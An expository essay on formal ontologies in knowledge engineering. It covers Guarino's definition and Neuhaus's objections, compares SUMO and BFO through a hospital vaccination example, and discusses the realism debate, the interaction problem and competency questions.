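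Guarino recommended first agreeing on a single top-level ontology to prevent this kind of false agreement, which he thought especially likely when each local ontology covers only the relations that matter in one context. In the example, each designer would have to place "on" under some general relation. A would probably choose one like support, which never holds between a thing and itself, and B one like membership of the same group, which always does. A reasoner could then detect the conflict.

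But the example is more direct evidence for stronger axioms than for shared ones. If A's designer had written that nothing is on itself, and B's designer that everything is on itself, the clash would have appeared without any top level. A shared top level mainly saves designers from having to think of such axioms. It is also an ontology with its own unintended models, so two designers could accept all its axioms about support and still understand the word differently.

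### Neuhaus's six objections

Guarino, Oberle and Staab (2009), in *What Is an Ontology?*, gave a later version of the definition, which became a standard reference. In a short 2017 paper, *On the Definition of 'Ontology'*, Neuhaus writes that he had long considered the 2009 paper the best available answer to the question in its title. He then gives six arguments against it, three technical and three philosophical.

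One technical argument is that no model of an OWL ontology can be an intended model, because intended models are first-order models and an OWL model is a structure with ten components and two separate domains. The set of intended OWL models is therefore empty, and its best approximation would be an ontology that contradicts itself, which also has no models. Neuhaus rejects defining a separate kind of conceptualization for OWL, because the theory was supposed to explain how the Latin "feles" and the German "Katze" share a meaning, and that requires concepts that don't depend on a language. It would probably be simpler to translate the OWL axioms into first-order logic before comparing models, since most description logics are parts of first-order logic.

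Neuhaus also objects to the phrase "as well as possible." A designer of the blocks ontology who stopped at 27 extensions could have come closer, so the definition, taken literally, excludes her ontology. Almost no existing ontology would qualify, because someone could always add an axiom. He notes that Guarino's 1998 definition doesn't contain the requirement. Shortly before that definition, the amended text includes a similar phrase, but also the weaker condition that the axioms admit every intended model. The unfinished blocks ontology satisfies that condition, so the objection applies more to the wording than to the idea.

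The remaining technical argument is harder to answer. In the formal definition, all worlds have the same domain D. An ontology of subway systems with the class Passenger would need a D that contains everyone who could possibly ride a subway, including people who were never born, and perhaps robots and aliens. Since every intended model has this same D, they all contain the same number of things, and a conscientious designer ought to add an axiom that at least 7.5 billion things exist. For the three blocks, she would have to add an axiom that exactly three things exist. No designer intends such axioms. Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025), in *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, suggest a logic in which the domain varies from world to world. This logic would answer the objection, but they leave it for later work.

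The philosophical arguments concern the claim, in the 2009 version, that conceptualizations are typically in people's minds. Neuhaus replies that a subway designer's brain would then have to contain every situation a subway could be in and every possible passenger. Guarino and Giaretta's earlier paper suggests a partial answer. They informally describe a conceptualization as a set of rules that someone uses to tell whether one block is on another, and people can know a rule without listing its cases. But then the conceptualization is the rule rather than the function. Guarino admits in a footnote that his functions can't distinguish "triangle" from "trilateral," because every figure with three angles has three sides. Yet someone could plausibly learn one idea without the other.

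Neuhaus also argues from his own ignorance about trees. He knows that aspens and birches are different kinds of deciduous tree with white bark, but he can't tell them apart in a forest. If his concept of a birch were a function from worlds to sets of birches, it would pick out the birches in any forest. A defender might say that he has the function but doesn't know which world he is in. Neuhaus answers that if he studied the leaves, his concept of a birch would change, while the set of birches in each world would stay the same. This argument seems decisive against identifying concepts with such functions, though not against using the functions to describe what a word is supposed to pick out.

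Neuhaus's last argument is that large ontologies have many authors. Nobody has a conceptualization that covers the whole Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, because each contributor knows one area well and relies on colleagues for the rest. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the conceptualization might be collective, spread over many minds. Neuhaus found the idea interesting but asked how it would relate to what each individual thinks.

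Fabry and colleagues accept that these criticisms are relevant but keep the functions as practical tools for specifying meaning, without claiming that they are in anyone's head. This keeps the mathematics that the blocks example needs.

### An ontology as an annotated document

Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, proposed instead that an ontology is a document containing a vocabulary, annotations that explain it, and a logical theory, which together enable a competent user to work out the intended interpretation. Annotations include definitions in ordinary language, labels, comments and pictures.

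He argues for including the words and annotations using one-line theories. One makes the classes P and R disjoint, another does the same for Dog and GermanShepherd, and another for Biology and Chemistry. Logically, they don't differ significantly. But the theory about P and R is not an ontology, because nobody can tell what it is about, while the one about dogs is a false ontology. If the author labels P and R "Dog" and "German Shepherd", the theory about them becomes a false ontology too. If a comment beside the axiom describes the German Shepherd as a popular breed of dog, the comment contradicts the axiom, but an OWL reasoner can't detect this. A comment that a, b and c are wooden blocks likewise excludes the queues, which no first-order axiom could do.

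Neuhaus treats conceptualizations as black boxes, much as Newell treated agents. All that matters is whether someone who has a given conceptualization judges a statement about a situation to be true, false or undetermined. "Undetermined" allows for people who, for example, can't tell a birch from an aspen. An ontology correctly specifies a team's conceptualizations if none of them makes any of its assertions false and each assertion is true according to at least one of them. A phone manufacturer's designers and recycling specialists can therefore write one ontology together, although neither group understands the other's part. They may even contradict each other on points the ontology leaves open, as the hospital and the insurer could about waiting lists.

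However, the definition relies on a competent reader and has no equivalent of comparing 15 extensions with the 13 intended ones. Neuhaus leaves to later work the question of how complete an ontology's axioms are.

He also states a theorem that if the team's conceptualizations are correct about some part of reality, and the ontology specifies them correctly, then the ontology is correct about that part of reality. This doesn't follow from his definitions as he words them. He counts a conceptualization as correct if it makes no mistakes in the situations it covers, even if it doesn't cover them all. Suppose the insurer's designer has only considered patients with policies. Each patient has an insurer in every situation he has considered, so his conceptualization is correct, and an ontology that asserts that every patient has an insurer specifies it correctly. The assertion is still false of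 the tourist who pays cash. The theorem does hold if, for each assertion, someone whose conceptualization makes it true has considered every situation that can arise.

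## What SUMO and the Basic Formal Ontology commit their users to

Guarino advised designers to agree on one top-level ontology before combining their local ones. Designers who follow this advice must accept the general claims about things, events and people in the one they choose. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) and the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) are two of the best known, and they differ widely in what their users must accept. SUMO has terms for what people know, want and intend, while none of BFO's 36 classes is a class of people.

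A case at the hospital helps to compare them. On Monday Clara, a nurse at St Mary's, vaccinates Anna against measles. She is due to vaccinate Ben on Tuesday, but he wakes with a fever and the ward cancels. The insurer has to know about both appointments, because it pays for Anna's vaccination and owes the hospital a small fee for Ben's cancellation.

### SUMO

Ian Niles and Adam Pease presented SUMO in *Towards a standard upper ontology* (2001) as a starting document for an IEEE-sanctioned working group of engineers, philosophers and information scientists. Much of its content came from existing general ontologies that had no licensing restrictions, which they translated into one language. These included James Allen's axioms about time, Guarino's theory of parts and contact, Barry Smith's ontology of boundaries and several formal representations of plans. Smith later helped create BFO, SUMO's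 main rival.

SUMO has since grown mostly through additions for particular fields. Its change log, Ontology Portal's *What's New*, records the first batch of domain ontologies in July 2004 and a set on military devices, processes and people in 2006. Including these additions, SUMO now has about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, according to the project's home page, Ontology Portal's *Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO)*. The subjects range from food and hotels to viruses, emotions and weapons of mass destruction.

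SUMO is written in SUO-KIF, which puts the relation first, so (instance Clara Human) means that Clara is a human. Most of SUMO is first-order, but some constructs are higher-order, according to TPTP's *SUMO*, an overview from a library of test problems for theorem provers. The important one here, which has no equivalent in OWL, lets a relation take a whole sentence as an argument.

Entity is at the top of SUMO and divides into Physical and Abstract. Physical things are either Objects, such as Clara and her syringe, or Processes, such as Monday's vaccination. In the November 2001 release, the entry for *Process* describes processes as things that happen rather than endure, and that have stages. Abstract contains numbers, classes, relations and propositions. By Quine's test, a user who records that some number was the dose in milliliters is committed to numbers.

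Ontology Portal's *SUMO Conformance Test* requires adopters to use SUMO's terms with the meanings SUMO gives them, and to define any new term using those terms or others defined from them. The adopter's statements, combined with SUMO, must also not imply a contradiction in first-order logic. This last condition resembles Gruber's guarantee of consistency, but it covers all of SUMO, including parts that the adopter never uses. It also can't be fully checked. Given enough time and memory, a theorem prover will find a contradiction if there is one, but no program can confirm in every case that there is none.

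### SUMO's terms for minds and purposes

In SUMO's 2001 release, an IntentionalProcess is a process that a CognitiveAgent deliberately sets in motion. A CognitiveAgent is a sentient agent with responsibilities and the ability to reason, deliberate and make plans, which its entry describes as "essentially the legal/ethical notion of a person". Every human belongs to this class, and chimpanzees, dolphins and extraterrestrials may too.

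SUMO's entry for the relation *agent* describes an agent as voluntarily initiating an action, and an axiom there makes something an Agent exactly when it is the agent of some process. Human is a subclass of CognitiveAgent, which is a subclass of Agent, so SUMO implies that every human has voluntarily initiated something. A hospital that records the birth of an unconscious baby is therefore committed to the claim that the baby voluntarily initiates something at some point in its life. Another axiom makes the agent of any Learning process a CognitiveAgent. An engineer who enters that a program learned to read X-rays, and names the program as the agent, is also committed to the claim that the program is a person in the sense just quoted.

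Recent copies of SUMO's files keep much of this vocabulary, although in documentation from February 2026 the class AutonomousAgent seems to have replaced the general class Agent. In an April 2025 copy of SUMO's main file, Merge.kif, Ontology Portal's *wants* restricts wanting to CognitiveAgents and explains it as believing that something will satisfy one of one's goals. Knowing has the same restriction, and Ontology Portal's documentation adds that it entails conscious awareness, so the term can't express tacit knowledge. If the hospital's programmers write that the billing program knows that Anna has a policy, they commit themselves to the program being a CognitiveAgent and, if they follow the documentation, a conscious one.

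SUMO users can state a thing's purpose for a particular agent with *hasPurposeForAgent*, or leave out the agent with *hasPurpose*. The 2001 entry for *hasPurpose* calls this a conventional goal, "a goal with a neutralized agent's intention". The phrase probably came from medicine. Niles and Pease merged ontologies from several sources into SUMO, including a biomedical institute of Italy's National Research Council, and the Council's *Relation CONVENTIONAL-GOAL-OF* uses the same words. Its explanation adds that a machine process may have outcomes but not goals.

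Under an axiom in SUMO's entry for *hasPurposeForAgent*, anything that has a purpose has it for some agent. A user who writes that the syringe is for injecting therefore also asserts that it has that purpose for someone, without having to say who. *hasPurpose* is still in use, and in a copy from March 2026, *Term Intersection*, it appears in the axiom for Protecting, whose purpose is to prevent or hinder harm to some object.

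### The vaccination in SUMO

The 2001 release of SUMO has a class *Poking*, a subclass of *IntentionalProcess*, for bringing something long and narrow into contact with an object and sometimes piercing it. If the hospital makes *Vaccinating* a subclass of *Poking*, it can describe Monday's event in four lines.

```
(instance Vaccination1 Vaccinating)
(agent Vaccination1 Clara)
(patient Vaccination1 Anna)
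(instrument Vaccination1 Syringe1)
```

Here, "patient" is a grammatical term for whatever an action is done to, so a door can be the patient of an opening. To record that Clara is a nurse, the hospital can use the relation occupiesPosition, which links a person, a position and an organization. The 2001 release also has a class *PersonBySocialRole*, but each of its members must be the agent of some organizational process, so Clara couldn't belong to it until she had been the agent of one.

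From the first two lines, a reasoner can infer that Clara is a CognitiveAgent and that the vaccination had a purpose for her, because SUMO has an axiom to that effect for every agent of an IntentionalProcess. It can't infer which purpose. Clara may have wanted to protect Anna or to finish her list, for example, and the hospital has to add this itself if it matters. If a robot gave the injection and the hospital entered it as the agent, the reasoner would infer that the robot had a purpose too. The hospital can avoid this by entering the robot as the instrument.

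Classifying the syringe as an Artifact also commits SUMO's users to somebody having deliberately made it, because the documentation defines an Artifact as an object with separable parts that is the product of an IntentionalProcess. Other classes include a particular purpose in their definitions. A TherapeuticProcess, for example, is for curing or improving a disease or reducing the pain it causes. Anna doesn't have measles, so her vaccination isn't a TherapeuticProcess, although a clerk might well classify it as one.

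Ben's vaccination is harder to represent. Processes are physical and actually occur, so the hospital can't enter the vaccination as an instance of Vaccinating. If it did, the axioms would imply that Clara had initiated it. But the booking did take place, and the hospital can describe what it was for.

```
(hasPurpose Booking2
  (exists (?V)
    (and (instance ?V Vaccinating)
         (agent ?V Clara)
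         (patient ?V Ben))))
```

The hospital doesn't assert the sentence that starts with "exists", because that sentence is an argument of hasPurpose. A further statement can deny that any such vaccination occurred, but it needs a date, or it would also deny any vaccination Clara gave Ben in other years.

According to SUMO's own documentation, first-order rules of inference don't preserve truth inside that argument. Every Vaccinating is a Poking, so the sentence about Ben implies that Clara pokes him, but nobody made the booking in order to have Ben poked. A designer must therefore either stop the reasoner from drawing conclusions there, and lose some correct ones, or accept some false statements of purpose.

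### The Basic Formal Ontology

Barry Smith and Pierre Grenon developed BFO in the early 2000s at an institute for ontology and medical information science in Leipzig. In 2021 ISO and IEC published it as an international standard, ISO/IEC 21838-2, the second part of a series on top-level ontologies. *gUFO* (Almeida, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a rival ontology, reports that the requirements in Part 1 include a version in OWL. BFO also has a fuller version in first-order logic.

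The most general of BFO's 36 classes is Entity, which divides into continuants and occurrents. Continuants, such as Clara, are wholly present at every moment they exist. Occurrents unfold over time and have earlier and later parts. They include processes, the boundaries of processes, and regions of time and of spacetime. This resembles SUMO's division of physical things into objects and processes, but BFO has no separate branch for abstract things and applies its division to everything. Continuants divide further according to what they depend on.

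| Class | What it means | At St Mary's |
|---|---|---|
| Independent continuant | It doesn't need a bearer, and it may bear qualities, roles and the like. | Clara, the syringe, the space inside the ward |
| Specifically dependent continuant | It needs one particular bearer and can't move to another. | Anna's temperature, Clara's role as a nurse |
| Generically dependent continuant | It needs some bearer, but any suitable one will do, so it can exist in several copies. | The vaccination schedule, on a screen or on paper |

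Some specifically dependent continuants are realizable, meaning they can be manifested in processes. In BFO, these include roles, dispositions and functions. Like many of BFO's basic terms, these have elucidations, which are explanations for readers that aren't meant to be complete, non-circular definitions. The table closely follows the wording of the elucidations.

| Term | Elucidation | At St Mary's |
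|---|---|---|
| Disposition | A realizable entity whose loss would mean a physical change in its bearer. Its realization occurs when and because the bearer is in special physical circumstances, and in virtue of the bearer's physical make-up. | The needle's tendency to spread infection if someone reuses it |
| Function | A disposition that exists in virtue of a physical make-up which the bearer has because it came into being, through evolution or intentional design, in order to realize processes of a certain sort. | The syringe's function of injecting liquids |
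| Role | A realizable entity that exists because its single bearer is in special physical, social or institutional circumstances in which it does not have to be. Its loss would not change the bearer's physical make-up. | Clara's role as a nurse |

If Clara resigns, her role ends without any change to her body, whereas a syringe whose plunger cracks has changed physically and may have lost its function. A cook who decorates cakes with a clean syringe gives it a role rather than a function, because its makers didn't design it for icing. In BFO, the bearer of a function must be an independent continuant, so the hospital's billing program has no function, although the computer that runs it can have one.

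The phrase "intentional design" is the only place in these 36 classes where a human purpose clearly enters, and a reasoner can't use it. BFO's axioms make every function a disposition, but none expresses what "in order to" adds. If a clerk files the needle's tendency to spread infection under Function, the software won't report an error, so someone has to catch the mistake by knowing that nobody designs needles to spread infection.

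BFO has no classes for numbers, persons, agents, intentions or plans. Its designers leave most of these to ontologies that extend it. The Information Artifact Ontology adds documents, data and plan specifications, which state actions and objectives. The Ontology for Biomedical Investigations adds the planned process, a process that carries out a plan specification. The Common Core Ontologies, a set covering many fields at a middle level of generality, add persons, organizations, acts and the agents who perform them. Numbers mostly remain outside the hierarchy, as values that OWL supplies.

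### The vaccination in BFO

In BFO, a *process* must be an occurrent that has some temporal proper part and, at some time, a material participant. Monday's vaccination qualifies, and Clara, Anna and the syringe all participate in it. But with BFO alone the hospital can't state directly who vaccinated whom, because all three have the same participation relation to the process. The hospital can add that the process realizes Clara's role as a nurse, Anna's role as a patient and the syringe's function, or it can use the relation between an act and its agent from the Common Core Ontologies.

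Recording that Clara is a nurse takes more statements in the Basic Formal Ontology than in SUMO. The hospital needs an entry for Clara, another for her nurse role, and a third to link the two. The ontology treats the role as an entity with its own beginning and end, so the hospital can record when she held it.

None of this implies that anyone intended anything. Described only with BFO's own classes, Monday's event could be an accident in which a needle entered an arm. But if the hospital makes Vaccination a subclass of planned process, there must be a plan with an objective. Ontologies in other fields also use classes that require a plan. The biopharmaceutical part of the Industrial Ontologies Foundry's March 2026 release, which builds on BFO, includes *material addition process*, a planned process that physically introduces a material entity into or onto another one or a site. This seems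 to cover an injection as well as the filling of a tank, and anyone who uses the term for either accepts that there was a plan.

Ben's vaccination was planned but never happened, so it can't be a planned process, which is a kind of process. The extensions can instead represent the plan to vaccinate him. The ward's schedule contains a plan specification, and when Clara takes on the task, she bears a plan. A plan is a realizable entity, which can exist without being realized, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Clara's plan therefore exists until it lapses on Tuesday.

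The ontology must still state what the plan was for. The plan can refer to Ben, who exists, but not to his vaccination, which never took place. Suppose the ward names the plan p2 and adds an axiom that whatever realizes p2 is a vaccination. In description logic, this is {p2} ⊑ ∀realizedIn.Vaccination, where {p2} is the class whose only instance is p2. On Tuesday a clerk records that nothing will ever realize p2, which is written {p2} ⊑ ∀realizedIn.⊥. Because nothing realizes p2, it now follows that whatever realizes p2 is an X-ray, or a member of any other class. The axiom therefore no longer distinguishes a cancelled vaccination from a cancelled X-ray, though the insurer may owe a different fee for each. The usual repair is to add a class of vaccination plans alongside the class of vaccinations, and to do the same for every other procedure. An annotation for human readers then has to explain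 how each pair of classes is connected.

| Fact | In SUMO | In BFO and its extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Clara is a nurse. | One statement, with a position and an organization | A role that inheres in her |
| Clara vaccinated Anna. | Direct, through agent and patient | Needs roles or a relation from an extension |
| The vaccination had a purpose. | Follows for Clara, though not which purpose | Only if it is a planned process |
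| The syringe is for injecting. | A purpose, which somebody must have | A function, which depends on its design |
| The dose was 0.5 milliliters. | The number is an abstract entity | The number is a data value outside BFO's classes |
| The ward cancelled Ben's vaccination. | A sentence inside the purpose of the booking | A plan that was never realized, with a class to identify its kind |

Someone who only needs to record what moved where and when would do better with BFO, because SUMO attaches a purpose and a person to the injection at once. SUMO represents the cancelled appointment more directly, but is harder to reason with safely.

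### DOLCE and UFO

Guarino and his colleagues designed DOLCE to capture the categories behind ordinary language and thought. The Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO) comes partly from DOLCE and adds a theory of types. In gUFO, its lightweight OWL version, a user can mark Person as a kind, which is rigid in Guarino's sense, and Nurse as a role, which isn't. If the insurer then marked Policyholder as a role and made Person a subclass of it, a checking program would report the mistake. Almeida and colleagues complain that BFO doesn't support types, that it admits no abstract entities such as sets and numbers, and that this could cause difficulties in some domains, including the social one. They also find its jargon hard to use. Ben's case partly supports their complaint about types. In gUFO, the class Vaccination can also serve as an individual, so an appointment can point directly to it. A large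 OWL version of DOLCE has separate classes for plans and for the execution of workflows.

BFO's defenders can reasonably answer part of this criticism. They hold that the classes of a scientific ontology stand for universals, the types that scientists find in reality. BFO's first-order version can refer to universals directly, so the criticism applies mainly to the OWL version. Almeida and colleagues concede that OWL can't express the rules that detect bad taxonomies. They wrote them in SHACL, the closed-world checking language, and a BFO user could write similar ones. In the social domain, BFO's roles already depend on institutional circumstances, and the Common Core Ontologies include organizations. Almeida and colleagues also mention a sustainability ontology that other researchers have aligned with both BFO and gUFO. BFO's defenders have a weaker answer for abstract entities, because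 BFO excludes them on principle. Anyone who needs to treat a number as a thing with properties of its own must go beyond BFO.

Almeida and colleagues also criticize how BFO's main OWL version handles time. In that version, a needle is part of a syringe if it is part of it at some time. A separate file distinguishes being part at some time from being part at all times, but the ward still can't state that Clara attached the needle at nine and removed it at ten. gUFO can state this using a situation with a start and an end. BFO's first-order version avoids the problem because its relations take a time as an argument.

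A user who commits to an upper ontology through OWL often commits to only part of it. Almeida and colleagues report that for one fragment of UFO there are 12,288 ways to fit as many axioms as possible into the logic behind OWL 2. Each way drops some axioms, and they found no clear reason to prefer any one of them.

### Who uses them

The IEEE owns SUMO, but its working group never made it an official standard. People still maintain and use it. A *Manifest* from August 2026, on a server at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists nearly 70 files in the SUMO knowledge base, on subjects including medicine, emotion, household appliances and naval modeling. The project's site now offers a corpus for training machine-learning systems to translate English into logic. The IEEE's 2015 robotics ontology extends SUMO.

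BFO has more official support. Besides the ISO/IEC standard, a January 2024 memorandum made BFO and the Common Core Ontologies baseline standards for formal ontologies in the US Department of Defense and the intelligence community. Many biomedical ontologies build on BFO through the OBO Foundry, a collaboration that sets shared design principles. The Industrial Ontologies Foundry also builds on it, for manufacturing. DOLCE has been Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series since 2023. UFO is in the process of becoming Part 5, and Almeida and colleagues list a Dutch public health care institute and a project on investigating crimes against children among the users of gUFO.

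Official adoption is good evidence that an ontology is stable and that many organizations can agree on it, but weaker evidence that BFO represents hospital appointments better than SUMO would. *Time is ripe to embrace the scientific approach in Applied Ontology*, a journal editorial from about 2020, argues that most foundational ontologies share their core assumptions and that nobody knows whether their remaining differences matter in practice, because too few people have studied the question. It cites the Industrial Ontologies Foundry as a missed opportunity because the participants preferred to go ahead without testing how well different ontologies captured what their industry needed.

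Lämmel (2026), in *Towards an Ontology for the Foundations of Software Languages*, considered BFO, DOLCE, gUFO and several other upper ontologies for an ontology to support computer science teaching, but imported none of them. He observed that BFO focuses on space and time, but that space doesn't matter for programming languages and time would matter only if he covered processes such as software development. He used some design patterns that had grown out of DOLCE and left open whether to align his work with gUFO later.

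## Should an ontology describe reality or serve a task?

Lämmel judged BFO by what his students would need, much as Gruber judged designs by their purpose rather than by "Truth". Barry Smith, who helped create BFO, and his colleague Werner Ceusters think that developers of scientific ontologies should aim to describe the types of things that exist, because they can then fit separately built ontologies together. Gary Merrill of North Carolina State University agrees with much of their practical advice but denies that this advice depends on whether types exist.

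The question is whether the hospital or the insurer could be wrong about what a patient is, or whether they only need to choose a definition that suits their exchange.

### The case for types

Smith and Ceusters's *Ontological realism* (2010) sets out a method for building ontologies that scientists can share. It distinguishes particulars, such as Anna, which exist only once, from types, or universals, such as organism or death, which can have any number of instances. A report that AIDS is spreading through Asia is about a collection of particular cases, while the statement that HIV causes AIDS is about a type of disease.

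1. Scientists who want to combine results from different laboratories need to describe them in the same terms.
2. Ontologies can supply the terms, but they have been so successful that groups keep writing new ones, which don't match.
3. Developers therefore have to accept common limits on what they put into an ontology.
4. Concepts can't provide the limits, because anyone can combine two concepts into a third, and different groups will make different combinations.
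5. Types can provide them, because two types don't automatically combine into another type, and scientists already have ways of finding out which types there are.
6. So developers should treat each term in a shared scientific ontology as referring to a type.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about concepts. A developer can combine nausea and vomiting to form "nausea or vomiting," "vomiting without nausea" and so on. With "and," "or" and "not," two independent concepts yield 16 logically distinct combinations, three yield 256, and ten yield a number with 309 digits. Two hospitals that each pick the few combinations they find useful will probably not pick exactly the same ones.

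Smith and Ceusters have no method for recognizing types. They count electron, planet and organism as types, but not "organism belonging to the King of Spain," since the King's organisms are alike only in who owns them. They also exclude "known allergy" and "pneumonia diagnosed by inspection of sputum sample," because these terms partly describe what doctors know. Scientists settle the list over time by using some terms in their theories and dropping others, as they dropped "phlogiston." Until then, a developer assumes that a term refers to a type, knowing that this may be false.

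On this view, a patient is a human being who stands in a certain relation to a hospital or an insurer, and neither office's term "patient" names a type. Developers can still define such terms from types. Smith and Ceusters, for example, define "thing that has been measured" as anything that was the target of an act of measurement. The hospital's patients would be humans with a certain role, the insurer's would be humans whom a policy covers, and the two groups would get different labels. The labels would keep the two offices from confusing their totals, but the offices would still have to decide which group to count for a given bill.

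The method leaves some room for purposes. The strict rules apply to what Smith and Ceusters call reference ontologies, which record the settled part of a science. They credit this restriction to settled science with keeping the term "gene" out of the Gene Ontology. For provisional research or a particular job, they recommend application ontologies, which developers build, as far as possible, by extending reference ontologies.

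### Merrill's objection

Merrill (2010) criticized this position in two papers in the journal *Applied Ontology*, and Smith and Ceusters wrote their paper as a reply to the first. Merrill agreed with many of their criticisms of older medical terminologies and found some of their proposals promising. His argument against their realism has roughly these steps.

1. Smith and Ceusters treat general terms as if they were names. "Pizza" in "John loves pizza" would then have to name something, as "Mary" does in "John loves Mary," and that something would be a universal.
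2. Nobody has to treat general terms this way, because modern logic has predicates, which can be true of things without naming anything.
3. The errors in the older terminologies are errors of logic and meaning, so developers who understand logic and the philosophy of language can avoid them.
4. The good advice therefore neither follows from realism nor requires it.

Smith and Ceusters reject the first step's account of their view. They say that only some scientific terms refer to types, and that it would be naive to draw such conclusions from a sentence about pizza.

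Quine's criterion helps with the second step. Lipitor is a drug that lowers cholesterol by inhibiting an enzyme. According to Smith and Ceusters, Merrill would write this with two predicates, along the lines of ∀x (Lipitor(x) → Inhibitor(x)), so that whatever is Lipitor is an inhibitor of that enzyme. The variable x ranges over portions of the drug, so by Quine's test the sentence requires no universals. (It doesn't even require any Lipitor.)

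The third step seems right about many of the errors. In a thesaurus published by the US National Cancer Institute, Smith and Ceusters found Entity listed as a kind of Conceptual Entity, which they compare to saying that an apple is a kind of green apple. They also found "door" filed under Geographic Area, along with Alabama and France. They blame confusion about the word "concept," but a reader can see that a door is not a geographic area without ever having considered whether universals exist. They concede that such errors don't show that developers must give up concepts altogether.

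### The reply

Smith and Ceusters reply that Merrill has mistaken a method for a metaphysical doctrine. They say their method "stands in no logical relation" to the question of whether universals exist. Someone who rejects universals, as some users of the method do, can take a statement that instances of a type exist to mean only that scientists may properly use the corresponding term in positive assertions.

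This is a large concession, because if the method has no logical relation to metaphysical realism, Merrill was right that it doesn't need realism. The two sides can still disagree about whether telling developers to assume that terms refer to types achieves anything a plainer instruction wouldn't.

Smith and Ceusters think that it does, because predicates are as easy to combine as concepts. They extract ten predicates, such as "promotes something," from one sentence about a drug that promotes blood vessel growth in animals, and say there are many more, although the sentence contains only a few general terms. They also cite a version of SNOMED CT that made a cancer drug bound to the protein albumin a subtype of both the drug and albumin, although no molecule is both. They think that letting authors use whatever forms of expression they like, a policy Merrill takes from the philosopher Rudolf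 Carnap, would be "the kiss of death" for ontology.

They are probably right that shared ontologies need limits. But their ban on joining terms with "or" and "not" is a rule about vocabulary, which developers can follow whatever they believe about universals. The same is true of most of their other rules. The last column below uses their own translation for people who reject universals.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | For someone who rejects universals |
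|---|---|---|
| Instantiation | Include a term only if experiments show that it has instances. | Unchanged |
| Single inheritance | Place each term under at most one parent by hand, and let a reasoner infer any others. | Unchanged |
| Path dependence | Prefer choices that fit the reference ontologies already in use nearby. | Unchanged |
| Obsoletion | Withdraw a term once it turns out not to refer to anything. | Withdraw it once scientists can no longer properly use it in positive assertions. |
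| Reference | Assume that each term refers to a type. | Assume that scientists can properly use each term in positive assertions. |

Smith and Ceusters are less convincing in their answer to Merrill, who asks why anyone should suppose that a term in one of their data entries names a universal. They compare this to asking why a right enumerated in the US Constitution is among the rights enumerated there, since their ontologies consist by definition of terms that they assume refer to universals. But writing a right into the Constitution makes it an enumerated right, whereas assuming that a term refers to something doesn't make it refer. Such assumptions are sometimes false, which is why the obsoletion rule exists.

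Part of the disagreement probably comes from their different jobs. Smith and Ceusters wanted to coordinate ontologies that others had yet to write. Merrill had described his work on a system at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline as a sort of scissors-and-paste engineering, in which he had to make flawed vocabularies work as he found them. A rule about what future ontologies should include would have helped him little.

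In his second paper, Merrill returned to what he saw as fundamental incoherencies in the realist approach and proposed an alternative that he thought would suit much of what Smith and Ceusters hoped to do. By then both sides held that developers could pursue most of the practical program without believing in universals.

That leaves the psychological claim that people who think they are describing reality write more consistent ontologies than people who think they are recording concepts. Smith and Ceusters support it by counting some 75 life-science projects that were using BFO and by quoting Harold Solbrig, a specialist in medical terminology. Solbrig had doubted the approach until he worked through their criticisms of the cancer thesaurus and found that it "(mostly) worked." This is a reason to take the method seriously, but there was no comparison group. Projects that adopted BFO also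 got a shared set of categories, more rules and a community of reviewers, and any of these might explain their success.

The realist rules can also exclude terms that scientists need. *Realism for scientific ontologies* (2010) objects to BFO's requirement that every class have instances in reality, because it is hard to show whether some unobservable entities exist and because scientists need to communicate about theories that may turn out to be false. Smith and Ceusters' own example is the Higgs boson, which physicists had not yet detected when the two wrote. Under BFO's rule, the term had no place in a reference ontology, although the physicists looking for the particle had to label their data somehow. An application ontology could have contained the term, but that would have put the vocabulary of a major experiment outside the system that was supposed to integrate scientific data.

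### The interaction problem

Gruber's argument needs only two premises. People design an ontology so that certain users can share certain information, and a designed thing is good to the extent that it does what its designers wanted. But if an ontology only has to serve its designers' purpose, one that suits one task may be useless for the next. Smith and Ceusters want exactly one reference ontology for each domain, which is feasible only if many tasks can use the same description.

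In 1988 the AI researchers Tom Bylander and B. Chandrasekaran argued that how people represent knowledge to solve a problem depends heavily on the problem and on the method of reasoning they apply to it. They called this the interaction problem. According to Guarino, they reasoned that the task largely determines which knowledge is worth encoding, and that the encoding has to let the program reason efficiently. At St Mary's, for instance, a scheduling program needs to know how long a vaccination takes, and a billing program needs its price. The scheduler also works fastest with appointments listed in order of time, while a program that diagnoses diseases might work better with rules that lead from symptoms to causes.

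The argument persuaded some people whose work had assumed the opposite. Van Heijst, Schreiber and Wielinga had defended a strict separation between knowledge of a domain and knowledge of how to solve problems in it, but by 1996 they were much less confident that this separation could work in practice.

Guarino replies that efficient encoding concerns the program, not what Newell called the knowledge level, where ontologies belong. The only issue left at that level is relevance. A fact that matters to only one task need not be about that task, so other tasks may be able to use it later. His example is driving, maintaining, troubleshooting and repairing a car. Traffic rules matter only to the driver, but all four tasks can use the same account of the car's structure if it is detailed enough. For Guarino, the task determines how much detail people need, and a developer who adds more than the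 current task requires is doing extra work now to allow reuse later.

Guarino makes a similar point about CASNET, a program that diagnoses glaucoma and ranks its hypotheses partly by cost. Van Heijst and colleagues treated its concept of cost as specific to CASNET's ranking, although their own library contained a general method for ranking by the ratio of weight to cost. Guarino would define CASNET's cost as a special case of the cost in that method and link it separately to the medical domain. A mechanic's program that ranks possible faults could then reuse the method without including any concepts about glaucoma.

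Guarino's solution would help the two offices. If they shared records of when a doctor referred each person, when treatment began and ended, and when each policy started and lapsed, each office could keep its own definition of a patient and count its patients from the same data.

But more detail can mean different kinds of detail. A hospital can record every minute of a treatment and still be unable to work out how far its patients traveled, if nobody asked for their addresses. Guarino admits that an engineer, a physicist and a chemist may describe one phenomenon in different ways, and that ontological commitments always reflect points of view to some extent. He also says that the intrinsic aspects of a piece of reality are intrinsic at least as a person's common sense perceives them. Describing these aspects is a weaker aim than describing the types that science discovers.

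### Competency questions

In 1995, Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox, who built ontologies of business enterprises at the University of Toronto, advised designers to start by describing the problem an ontology should help with, and then write down the questions it has to answer, which they called competency questions. The designers choose the terms that the questions require, restate the questions in logic, and add axioms until the answers follow. The basic test is whether T ∪ G ⊨ Q, meaning that a possible answer Q follows from the set of axioms T together with a set of particular facts G.

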